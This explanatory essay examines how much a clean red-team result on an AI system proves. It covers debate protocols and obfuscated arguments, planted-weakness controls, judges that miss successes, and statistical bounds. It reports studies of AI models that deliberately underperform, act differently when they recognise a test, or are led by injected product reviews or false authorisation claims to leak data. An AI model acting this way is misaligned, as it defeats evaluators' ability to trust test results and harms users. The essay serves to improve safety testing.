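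Theorists, including Geoffrey Irving of the OpenAI team, had raised the general problem several years before, much as cryptographers described a flaw in SHA-1, an algorithm for fingerprinting files, long before anyone exploited it. The mathematical results in favour of debate depend on debaters having unlimited computing power, so that they can find any flaw. Given such debaters, a judge with modest computing power can get correct answers to every problem in PSPACE, a very large class, and cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which contains PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters the judge can trust only answers in a much smaller class, MA. These are roughly the problems whose complete proofs are short enough to write out and check, so there is little need to debate them.

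The new finding in 2020 was that people could do it. Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater in an ordinary-language debate could often produce such an argument, and that this seemed hard to distinguish from honest play. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying, and they wrote that they had no fix.

They published example arguments for three physics questions but no figure for how often the tactic won. A fresh expert might also see a flaw that the argument's author can't find. When a reader asked in the discussion below the update whether other experts had looked at the arguments, the answer was "not systematically". Still, the update showed that an opponent doesn't have to be idealised to use the weakness, since human debaters had used it within the limits of an ordinary debate.

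### Why nobody had needed the tactic before

By the time of the update, the team had changed the rules many times to stop easier forms of dishonesty. The table lists some of these tactics and the team's responses.

| Dishonest tactic | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering the judge away from weak points | Each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim |
| Making true claims that are misleading when taken together | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
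| Changing what a word means | Cross-examination of an earlier copy of the opponent |
| Returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | A debater gives up a small part of the score to choose where the debate goes next |
| Making a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find | No fix in 2020 |

Barnes and Christiano write that obfuscated arguments can also cause confusion in free-form debates, but that it is less obvious how much a dishonest debater gains from them there, because so many other tactics are available. A debater who can win by deliberately misunderstanding a question has little reason to construct a long and subtle argument.

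The same weakness could therefore be of little use to a debater under the free-form rules but very useful under the later ones. Human debaters could lose track of a long argument in 2019 just as they could in 2020, but by then the team had closed off the easier ways to win. One of its fixes may also have made the weakness worse, because a rule that sends the debate down a single branch penalises an honest debater who picks the wrong one.

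A theoretical weakness that nobody used in a hundred red-team attempts may still be easy to exploit. If easier attacks were succeeding, the attackers had no reason to try it, so its absence from the records is almost no evidence that it is hard to use. The records become informative only once the easier attacks have stopped working and people have seriously tried to exploit the weakness.

A fix that works as intended can also make an old assessment out of date. For example, a refund limit on each customer would do this to the assessment of the shop's second-account weakness. A team that recommends a fix should therefore say which known weakness an attacker would probably turn to next, and test that weakness along with the fix.

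### From an open problem to a stated assumption

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) later designed a form of debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. Their paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, cites the human experiments as a sign that the problem is more than theoretical. In their protocol, one AI system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then chooses a claim to examine further and has to say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.

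The estimator no longer needs to find the flaw. Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. The claim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. After another split of the same kind, the error is about one point. Since the prover's reward depends on the size of the error it identifies, an obfuscated argument earns it very little.

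The drawback is that honest provers have a harder task, because the estimator can also make a correct argument look doubtful by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its claims. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the honest argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors about individual claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. They measure stability with a number, ρ (rho). If each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε.

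Their example is a drug that two thirds of published studies support. About a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and no two errors occur together, the chain is certain to contain an error.

The difference matters because the theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. At depth three, this is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/100,000,000 for the chain. An AI system would learn almost nothing from a reward that small.

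Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that they need stability for usefulness, not for safety. If an argument is unstable, an honest prover may fail to win with it, but an honest estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover. An exception arises when an unstable argument is made stable by supporting each claim with many pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol cannot check. For instance, ten medical studies that all relied on one faulty dataset would count as ten votes.

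The same assumption appears in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They list the absence of obfuscated arguments among their key assumptions and include stability as a claim. Their diagram has a box for the evidence supporting each claim, but they leave the one for stability blank and write that they are not yet sure how to support it.

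The blank box shows that the argument depends on stability and that nobody has established it. Elsewhere in the diagram, Buhl and colleagues give sufficient red-teaming as evidence that there are no problems beyond the ones they name. Keeping that evidence separate from the blank box prevents the common mistake of treating a clean result as evidence against a known weakness that the red team never tested. Buhl and colleagues also say that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument from their outline.

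### Tests in 2026

Researchers have since tested other parts of the proposal. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained AI agents to play the prover-estimator game and found that they didn't learn the honest play that the theory predicts. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, while others settled into play that conveyed no information. This weakens the safety case, which depends on training reaching the intended result, but it is a separate problem from stability, because agents might fail to learn to make an argument even if it is stable.

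*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports more encouraging results. In tests on code, logic and mathematics, AI judges that were capable enough to begin with did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues its case without an opponent. Better verdicts on these tasks don't show that the arguments were stable, or that a debater who tried to obfuscate would have failed.

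Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the stability requirement a primary limitation of their work and write that they are still trying to understand it. A direct test would introduce small errors into individual claims in arguments that AI systems have produced and measure how often the conclusion changes. The test would have to include the most damaging combinations of errors, because the definition of stability covers the worst case and an average over random errors could make a fragile argument look stable.

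## Would the campaign have found an exploit if there was one?

A campaign can end without an exploit because the design is strong or because the attack was weak, and the result looks the same either way. Medical laboratories handle a similar problem by testing a sample known to contain the disease alongside the patients' samples. If this sample, called a positive control, comes back negative, they don't trust the rest of the batch. For a red team, a positive control is a target known to be exploitable, which the team attacks in the same way as the real one.

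### Attacking something known to be broken

After many false clean results, researchers who work on image classifiers learned to test their attacks on models they knew were vulnerable. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences and reported that attacks on them failed, but later attacks broke most of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for such tests, suggests checking that the attack succeeds against a similar model without the defence, other defences known to be broken, and models broken on purpose.

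Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned the last of these suggestions into a standard test. They replace only the final layer of the defended network with one trained so that every test picture has at least one small alteration that is certain to change the network's answer. Then they rerun the original attack, which should find such an alteration if it is strong enough to support a claim about the defence.

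The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that stronger attacks broke the other two. Failing the test doesn't prove that a defence is weak, but it means the evaluation is no longer a reason to believe the defence is strong.

Zimmermann and colleagues also check that the test is not too easy. They try about as many random alterations on the modified network as the real attack tries, and if those work too, passing the test means little. Some defences also have a detector that rejects suspicious pictures, and a weak attack might pass the test while ignoring the detector. For these defences they add a second test, in which the attack has to find pictures that the detector does reject, and the attack has to pass both.

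### Ten planted weaknesses, six found

A human red team can't repeat its attack from scratch on a modified target, because the testers would remember their first attempt. Their employer can instead plant weaknesses in a copy of the design without telling them where.

Suppose a colleague plants ten weaknesses in a copy of the shop's refund agent, each of which lets an ordinary customer collect an undeserved refund. The testers attack the copy as they would the real agent and turn six of the ten into working exploits, a detection rate of 60 per cent. If a real exploit is as hard to find as the average planted one, a campaign like this would miss it about four times in ten. A rate like this is the starting point for calculating, usually with a likelihood ratio, how much a clean result should lower the estimated risk.

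Ten weaknesses are too few for a precise estimate, though. If the testers exploit six of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 26 to 88 per cent. The colleague also has to decide beforehand what counts as a find. If the testers notice eight of the weaknesses but exploit only six, the count should be six, because a clean result means that the campaign found no exploit.

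The four misses are more useful to the shop than the overall rate:

| Missed weakness | What the testers did | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Two in the way the agent handles photographs | Sent no photographs | The instructions |
| One that appears only late in a long chat | Gave up after five messages | The number of attempts |
| One that they triggered without noticing | Logged the attempt as a failure while the payment record was offline | The way they judge results |

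The team exploited six of the eight weaknesses it could reach by typing and neither of the two in photographs. The overall rate of 60 per cent describes neither kind of attack well, so the shop should look at the two separately.

The colleague should exploit each planted weakness herself before the campaign begins, because some may not work. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of language models that researchers each trained to hide a particular behaviour, so that others can test methods of finding it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models. To pass, a model had to show its hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed an ordinary model's by more than 20 percentage points, even at the low end of the uncertainty range. Only seven passed, so an auditor who found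 nothing in one of the other six might have missed very little.

A planted weakness can also be too obvious. *AuditBench* notes that models which freely confess their hidden behaviour are trivial to detect, so catching them is little evidence that testers could find concealed problems. The testers also must not know the answers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which one team had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Several techniques looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they knew which models were underperforming on purpose, so they don't count the results as strong evidence that the techniques would have won the game. They also offer no quantitative guarantees, since they had only ten planted models and one team looking for them.

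### Why real weaknesses may be harder to find

A team that finds most planted weaknesses may still miss real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) tested eight fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program huge numbers of inputs until one makes it crash. The experiments used more than 80 years of processor time. On 16 programs from a bug-finding competition, the fuzzers together found 828 of the 978 planted bugs. The same collection of programs also contained 50 publicly reported bugs that the developers had introduced by accident, and the fuzzers found none of them.

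Bundt and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from where the bugs are. The usual planting tool runs a program on an ordinary input and puts bugs in the code that input uses, so the planted bugs are close to code a fuzzer would explore anyway. Real bugs were more often in code that ordinary inputs seldom reach. Many of the planted bugs also depended on a simple check for one particular value, which modern fuzzers are good at guessing.

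Moving the planted bugs further away may make some of them impossible to find. In one program, the organisers placed 97 bugs at the edge of the code that earlier inputs had reached, and the fuzzers found one. That looks more like the result for real bugs, but nobody had confirmed that an input could trigger bugs of this kind.

A person who plants weaknesses in an AI agent probably has a similar bias, because she will put them where she can think of an attack, and the testers can often think of the same one. The shop should therefore treat 60 per cent as more likely too high than too low. It can reduce the bias by using real weaknesses that it has already fixed. For example, it could restore last year's version of the agent, with a flaw that a customer exploited and nobody designed for the testers to find. This works only if the testers haven't heard about the incident.

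### Instructions that steer the search

The shop's instructions left out photographs. Less drastic choices of wording matter too. Feffer and colleagues started from five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute and two other organisations. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, their bodies or their minds) and three levels of detail. The kind of harm named in the instructions mattered almost as much as the target model, and other features of the wording also had an effect. The choice among the five original texts shifted the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of about 1.16, even after the analysis allowed for differences such as length and whether the text contained examples.

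More detailed instructions sometimes made attacks less successful. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, 13.9 per cent of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general. The rate fell to 5.1 per cent when the instructions named loss of life, and was 5.3 per cent when they added a specific lethal threat. Part of this drop occurs because the model has stronger safeguards on the most dangerous topics. But a reader who saw only the results from the narrower instructions would overestimate how well GLM-5.2 resists requests for physical harm in general. For psychological harm, the most detailed wording had the highest success rate across all the targets, at 22.7 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent for the broadest wording and 16.0 per cent for the one in between.

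Instructions that included examples of attacks led to success in 21.7 per cent of cases, compared with 14.4 per cent for those without. The rate was 15.1 per cent for instructions that defined the harm and 18.7 per cent for those that didn't. These two comparisons are less reliable, because the examples and definitions came with the original five texts, which also differ in other ways. A team can still apply them by dividing its attempts among several versions of the instructions, so that one unlucky wording doesn't decide the result.

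### Attacks that never reach the target

A campaign can run thousands of attacks without testing the part of the design that matters. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe a common surprise in automated security testing. A scanner explores a web application and finishes normally, but one wrong login setting kept it logged out the whole time, so its results omit everything behind the login page. They also found that an AI agent responsible for one part of a test sometimes finished without writing its output. Unless a program checked for the missing file, the next stage skipped a whole class of weaknesses, and the gap looked the same as a clean result.

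Limited access has the same effect. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario in which an AI agent shops for a customer at an online store. The attacker, an outside seller who can post product reviews, tries to plant instructions in a review that the agent will read. A red team that could only chat with the agent would never test this route, even though any seller could use it.

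GreyZone is a set of 46 such scenarios in ten real agent applications, built to measure how well automated red-teaming services find weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues count an attack as unsuccessful only if the run was completed and left enough evidence to show that no violation took place. They separately record runs that broke down, because a timeout or an undelivered message doesn't show that the agent resisted the attack.

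A checking program uses the application's own records, some of which the attacker can't see, to determine whether a violation took place. It ignores what the agent claims to have done and what the red-teaming service reports. In one of the two trial runs, a service sent ten messages to a coding agent to try to get it to reveal a secret key. Zhou and colleagues searched all ten replies for the actual secret values and found none, and the execution record was consistent with this. That is good evidence that this attack failed, but they say only that the service did not demonstrate the attack under the tested conditions, which doesn't make the agent secure.

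By this rule, the shop's 400 refused chats count as failed attacks, while the twelve announced refunds count as neither successes nor failures.

### Too few attempts and too little skill

The other GreyZone trial shows how a low message limit can hide an exploit. The attacker, an ordinary member of a company's group chat, had five messages to get figures from a confidential memo. The agent refused the first three, accepted a false claim of authorisation in the fourth, and revealed the figures after the fifth. A campaign with a limit of four messages would have recorded a failed attack. A series of refusals is therefore weak evidence that the agent will refuse the next message, though one run can't show how often agents give in this way.

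Repeating an attempt can matter as much as persuasion, because AI models usually answer with some randomness. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 60 per cent for 90 attempts and about 98 per cent for 400.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, a small and by now old model. When they sent each request once, all three of their automatic judges agreed that the model had answered none. When they sent each request 100 times, the judges found at least one harmful answer for 100, 80 or 50 per cent of the requests, depending on the judge. One author read the answers and informally estimated the figure at roughly 42 per cent. A team that sent each request only once would have reported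 no harmful answers from a model that apparently answers about two in five of these requests when asked repeatedly.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. On another model, Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64 per cent of requests, and one that hides the request in a fictional story succeeded on 32 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues then gave the story attack five tries instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one. The story attack's success rate rose to 66 per cent, and the rewriting attack's fell to 16 per cent. A red team that had dropped the story attack after the first comparison would have lost the more effective attack.

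The attacker's skill also matters. In the instruction experiment, Feffer and colleagues first sent the attack prompts exactly as the attacking model had written them, and the attacks failed. They then switched to a method that revises each prompt in response to the target's answers, and about 17 per cent of attacks worked. A more capable attacking model succeeded more often. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have found no exploit in any of the five targets.

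### Judges that miss successes

Large campaigns usually rely on a program to decide whether each attack worked. Nguyen and colleagues applied three such judges to eight kinds of attack on three small models: a search for refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences, and an AI model that followed written scoring rules.

When attacks translated the request into a less common language, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, the phrase search counted 96 per cent of them as successes, but the AI model counted only 2.7 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues read the final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. These answers contained no refusal, so the phrase search counted them as successes.

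A judge can also miss successful attacks, which can produce a false clean result. The classifier found no successes among 150 uses of the story attack, while the AI model found 56. A team that relied on the classifier would have reported that the attack never worked. Nobody compared the judges with independent human labels, so it isn't certain that the classifier was wrong, but the disagreement is enough to make its count of zero untrustworthy.

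A judge that looks accurate can still cause this problem. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of genuine successes. If a campaign produces two and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it misses both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. But suppose the judge can't score half of the genuine successes, perhaps because a filter cut off the reply, and the software records these as failed attacks. The judge then detects only 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent, of genuine successes, and the chance of missing both rises to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30 per cent.

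| Genuine successes in the campaign | Chance of a false clean result with 90% detection | The same if half can't be scored and count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 55% |
| 2 | 1% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 17% |

Noumi and colleagues found this kind of record-keeping in PyRIT, a widely used red-teaming tool. They expect it to hide the worst cases in particular, because replies that a provider blocks or cuts short are often those where the attack was working. They propose recording "unscoreable" as a third outcome and reporting how many attempts fall under it.

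The table assumes independent errors, which is optimistic. A judge that doesn't recognise harmful advice inside a story will miss it every time, so more successes of that kind won't raise the chance of catching one.

Attempts to reduce false alarms can increase the number of misses. Noumi and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 attacks, of which 50 succeed. A judge that catches 90 per cent of successes but wrongly flags 30 per cent of failures reports 330 successes, of which only 45 are real. A second judge then checks these reports. It catches 85 per cent of the real successes and wrongly passes 10 per cent of the others, which leaves about 38 real successes and 29 false ones. People can review 67 reports much more easily than 330, but the campaign has lost about 12 of its 50 successes instead of five. For a campaign with only one real success, the chance of missing it rises from 10 per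 cent to about 24 per cent.

A team can check its judge separately by mixing confirmed successes into the records and counting how many the judge flags. The successes should cover different languages and styles of answer. The planted weaknesses also test the judge, but only together with every other step needed to report an exploit.

### Models that recognise a test

All these checks assume that the design behaves in the campaign as it will in use. An AI model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Researchers have deliberately built models that do this, and *AuditBench* lists several kinds, including some that underperform on purpose. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, a skilled team with plenty of time and a perfect judge could still find no exploit even though one would work in real use. More attempts wouldn't help, because the model could recognise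 those as tests too.

Ordinary planted weaknesses don't reveal this problem, because they work whether or not the model recognises a test. A team would have to plant a weakness that disappears under test conditions, as the sandbagging game did with poor performance, and see whether the testers notice. The team can also make the test as close to normal use as possible. GreyZone's scenarios run in real applications partly for realism, though some replace outside services such as email and share trading with simulations. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out behaviour found in deployed systems. Nobody has a detection rate for test recognition comparable to six out of ten, so if a model might recognise tests, the other checks can't remove the doubt about a clean result.

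### Is this a good use of the budget?

The person paying for the campaign may object that these checks take time away from attacking. If the testers spend four of the 20 tester-days the shop bought on planted weaknesses, they have a fifth less time to attack the real agent and might miss an exploit they would otherwise have found.

This objection is right for some campaigns. If the shop only wants a list of faults to repair, it should spend nearly all its effort on attacking. A team that finds a serious exploit early on has already shown that it can find at least that kind. And a campaign that lasts a single afternoon is too short for ten planted weaknesses.

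It is much weaker when the shop intends to rely on a clean result to release the agent. The 16 remaining days are then more useful if the shop knows what the testers can detect in that time. Running the control first also helps the shop decide how to use those days. If the testers had missed both photograph weaknesses on Monday, the shop could have changed their instructions on Tuesday and still had most of the week for attacks on the real agent.

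Many of the checks take little effort. Separating undelivered attacks from failed ones mostly requires proper records, and a few dozen known successes are enough for a first check of the judge. Feffer and colleagues describe rewriting instructions as "effectively free" compared with building stronger attackers. For automated attacks, a control can be as simple as running the same program on a second target. The 11 evaluations that failed Zimmermann and colleagues' test had already passed peer review, and a check of this kind could have exposed the weak attacks before anyone relied on the defences.

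## How far does a clean result lower the probability of an exploit?

The shop's testers failed to get a refund in 400 chats with the real agent, and they exploited six of the ten weaknesses that a colleague planted in a copy. The shop can use the 400 failures to estimate an upper limit on how often similar chats would get a refund. The six finds help it estimate the probability that the agent has an exploit the testers missed, which matters more to the shop.

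### What 400 refusals rule out

Assume for now that every chat has the same chance p of producing an undeserved refund, and that the chats are independent. One chat then gets nothing with probability 1 − p, and n chats all get nothing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

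When all 400 chats end in refusal, the 95 per cent upper limit on the attacks' success rate is 0.75 per cent, or about one chat in 134. If the true rate were higher, the team would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing 400 refusals in a row. Engineers call this limit the zero-failure bound because they count a successful attack as a failure of the design.

When n is large, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in their 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

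| Trials with no success | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests for testing AI models, has 520 prompts. A model that refuses all of them could still answer about one such request in 174.

The limit isn't an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero, but the shop has to plan for the rates the test didn't rule out. If dishonest customers start 10,000 chats a month, a success rate of 0.75 per cent means 75 undeserved refunds a month, worth up to £7,500 in total.

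The calculation takes no account of what anyone knew before the test, so it doesn't show a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is below 0.75 per cent. An engineer who has just seen three similar agents fail should be more worried after the test than a colleague who has seen three similar agents pass, yet both get the same upper limit.

### From a clean result to a probability

A likelihood ratio brings that earlier knowledge in. Kaur applies it to AI red-teaming by comparing two possibilities, an unsafe design and an acceptable one. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial succeeds against the unsafe design and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against the acceptable one. After n independent trials with no success, the likelihood ratio is

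[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

The new odds that the design is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the design is acceptable.

If a red-team campaign would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe designs and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, it is one ninth as likely to find nothing when the design is unsafe as when it is acceptable (0.1/0.9). A clean result would therefore lower the probability that the design is unsafe from 50 per cent to 10 per cent.

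If only q₀ changes, to 0.85, the ratio becomes 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, and the same person should still put the chance at 40 per cent. This team gets into nearly everything it attacks, so a week without a success is surprising against either kind of design, and bad luck explains it about as well as a strong design does.

| Chance that the design is unsafe, before the campaign | After a clean result with q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.1 | After a clean result with q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.85 |
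|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 90% | 50% | 86% |

Both teams could advertise a 90 per cent success rate against unsafe designs. Five independent clean campaigns by the less discriminating team have a combined ratio of about 0.13, so together they are still weaker evidence than one clean campaign by the other team.

A team can measure q₁ with a positive control. Measuring q₀ is harder because someone first has to find designs that really are acceptable. When q₀ can't be estimated, Kaur suggests using an upper bound. A higher q₀ makes a clean result weaker evidence, so any error is on the cautious side.

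Suppose "acceptable" means that the shop's agent has no exploit at all. The payment record shows whether a refund went through, so the team can't record a success against such an agent, and q₀ is zero. The team found six of ten planted weaknesses, so q₁ is about 0.6 and the ratio is 0.4. If the probability of an exploit was 50 per cent before the campaign, a clean result lowers it to 29 per cent. The confidence interval for q₁ runs from 0.26 to 0.88, which gives probabilities from 43 down to 11 per cent. All of these figures assume that a real exploit is no harder to find than the planted ones.

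Whether 29 per cent is low enough depends on what each mistake would cost. If releasing an exploitable agent would cost the shop 20 times as much as a needless delay, the shop should release the agent only when the odds of an exploit are below 1 to 20. Starting from even odds, that requires a likelihood ratio below 0.05, and one clean campaign gives 0.4. Four clean campaigns of the same quality would give 0.4⁴, or about 0.026, which is enough.

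The four teams would have to be independent, though. If they all follow the same instructions and send no photographs, q₁ for a photograph weakness is zero each time, the ratio stays at 1, and none of the four clean results lowers the probability of that weakness.

### What counts as one trial

When an automated test sends a fixed list of requests, each request can often count as a trial. But an expert who sends a hundred prompts, rewriting each one based on the last reply, has run only one trial. The prompts all reflect her ideas and blind spots, so if she has misunderstood how the agent works, all hundred may fail for the same reason. A second trial requires somebody else to start from scratch without seeing her notes. Kaur thinks that if evaluators misuse these formulas in their own favour, they will most likely do it by counting each adaptive prompt as a trial.

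If none of 100 trials succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. With one failed trial it is 95 per cent, because even a procedure that succeeds 95 times in 100 fails the other five. The 3 per cent would apply to single prompts, whereas the 95 per cent applies to whole campaigns by comparable experts.

One campaign can still be good evidence if somebody has measured how often such campaigns succeed. A single clean result from the team with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 divides the odds by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same if it had to distinguish rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent.

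The shop's 400 chats are somewhere between these cases. If the four testers compared notes and adjusted their lies, they ran something close to one trial, and the limit of 0.75 per cent is far too low.

Prompts from a fixed list can also be too alike. Suppose the testers had written 16 cover stories and sent each in 25 wordings. If the agent resists one wording of a story, it will probably resist most of the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ measures how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 400 chats give about as much information as 118 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.75 to roughly 2.5 per cent. If ρ is 1, the 400 chats count as only 16 independent ones, one per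 story, and the limit is about 17 per cent.

Dividing by the design effect is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the groups directly. But whatever model the team uses, when every attempt fails it can't tell from the data whether successes would have come in clusters, so it has to take ρ from somewhere else, such as an earlier version of the agent or the positive control.

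Published results don't always make the unit clear. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 test prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a rate between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters most to users because responses are what they receive.

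### How many clean trials a rare harm needs

Kaur's July 2026 preprint uses the likelihood ratio to calculate what a clean benchmark result can establish. A benchmark here is a fixed set of prompts and a fixed scoring method. The preprint compares an unsafe model that gives harmful answers at rate p with an acceptable model that gives them at half that rate. The table gives the number of independent clean trials needed to meet each standard of evidence.

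| Standard | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the unsafe model fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Unsafe model has under a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory, but readers can check these figures themselves. Recalculating them from the formula gives the same numbers.

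If a harm is ten times rarer, the test has to be about ten times larger. AdvBench's 520 prompts, if independent, are enough to lower the odds tenfold for a harm that occurs in 1 per cent of answers. If the harm occurs in 0.1 per cent of answers, an unsafe model would pass all 520 about 59 per cent of the time. None of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has more than 2,100 prompts.

Some harms are too rare for any practical number of trials to provide enough evidence of safety. Kaur assumes a limit of 100,000 independent trials and requires only that a clean result halve the odds of an exploit. The test can meet that standard only if the harm rate is at least about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one answer in 72,000. Even a perfect score on 100,000 prompts doesn't meet it for rarer harms, so a developer who wants to claim safety needs another kind of evidence.

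The boundary depends on two choices: the maximum number of trials and how far the odds must fall. A developer who could run a million trials would move the boundary to one harmful answer in 720,000, while one who wanted the odds to fall tenfold would reach it at about one in 22,000. Comparing the unsafe model with one that never gives harmful answers, rather than one that gives half as many, roughly halves the number of trials needed. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because nobody has good estimates of the rates.

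Kaur reports that when the unsafe rate is 1 per cent, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful answer. The arithmetic is right, but the finding is easy to misread because both results favour the safer model. An unsafe model should produce about five harmful answers in 520 prompts and an acceptable one between two and three, so one is fewer than expected from either. This reasoning works for comparing two rates. But when a red team's goal is to get one harmful answer, that answer is an exploit, and getting fewer than expected doesn't help the developer.

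### Learning from near misses

Counting only complete successes ignores how close the other attempts came. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use that information to predict what will happen when a model receives far more prompts than anyone tested.

A prompt that gets a refusal might still get a harmful answer once in a million repetitions. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They can often calculate it without repeating the prompt, because the model assigns a probability to any particular piece of text. They then fit a curve to the ten highest elicitation probabilities and extend it to estimate the highest one in a much larger set of prompts.

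A made-up example shows why it matters to extrapolate to more prompts than were tested. Suppose the most effective of 100 prompts works once in nine million tries, and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 3,000. Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of this probability shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in prompts. Here the natural logarithm halves, from −16 to −8. If it keeps halving, the most effective of 10,000 prompts would work once in 55 tries, and the most effective of 100,000 about once in seven. A test that sent 1,000 prompts once each would very probably find no exploit, but somebody who tried 100,000 would have a prompt that works within minutes if sent repeatedly.

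To check the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances and tested them on four Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model.

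A factor of ten is a wide margin, and because each forecast relies on ten prompts, it is sensitive to which prompts were sampled. In most of the experiments, the researchers also measured the probability of a specific harmful text, which is only a proxy for a useful answer. The forecast assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones and that nobody adapts to the model's replies. Within those limits, it can warn a developer about later failures even when testing produced none, which the zero-failure bound can't do.

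### What a fuzzer has yet to see

Software testers have the same problem on a larger scale, because a fuzzer can run for weeks without a crash and somebody has to decide when to stop it. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification rules didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or what remaining risk was acceptable, so the individual researcher decided, mostly from experience.

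Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a better method from ecology. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and keeps finding species she has seen only once can be fairly sure that many others have escaped her. If she has seen every species dozens of times, there are probably few left to find. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good had turned this idea into a formula during the Second World War, while working on German naval codes. The chance that the next observation is something new is about

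f₁ / n

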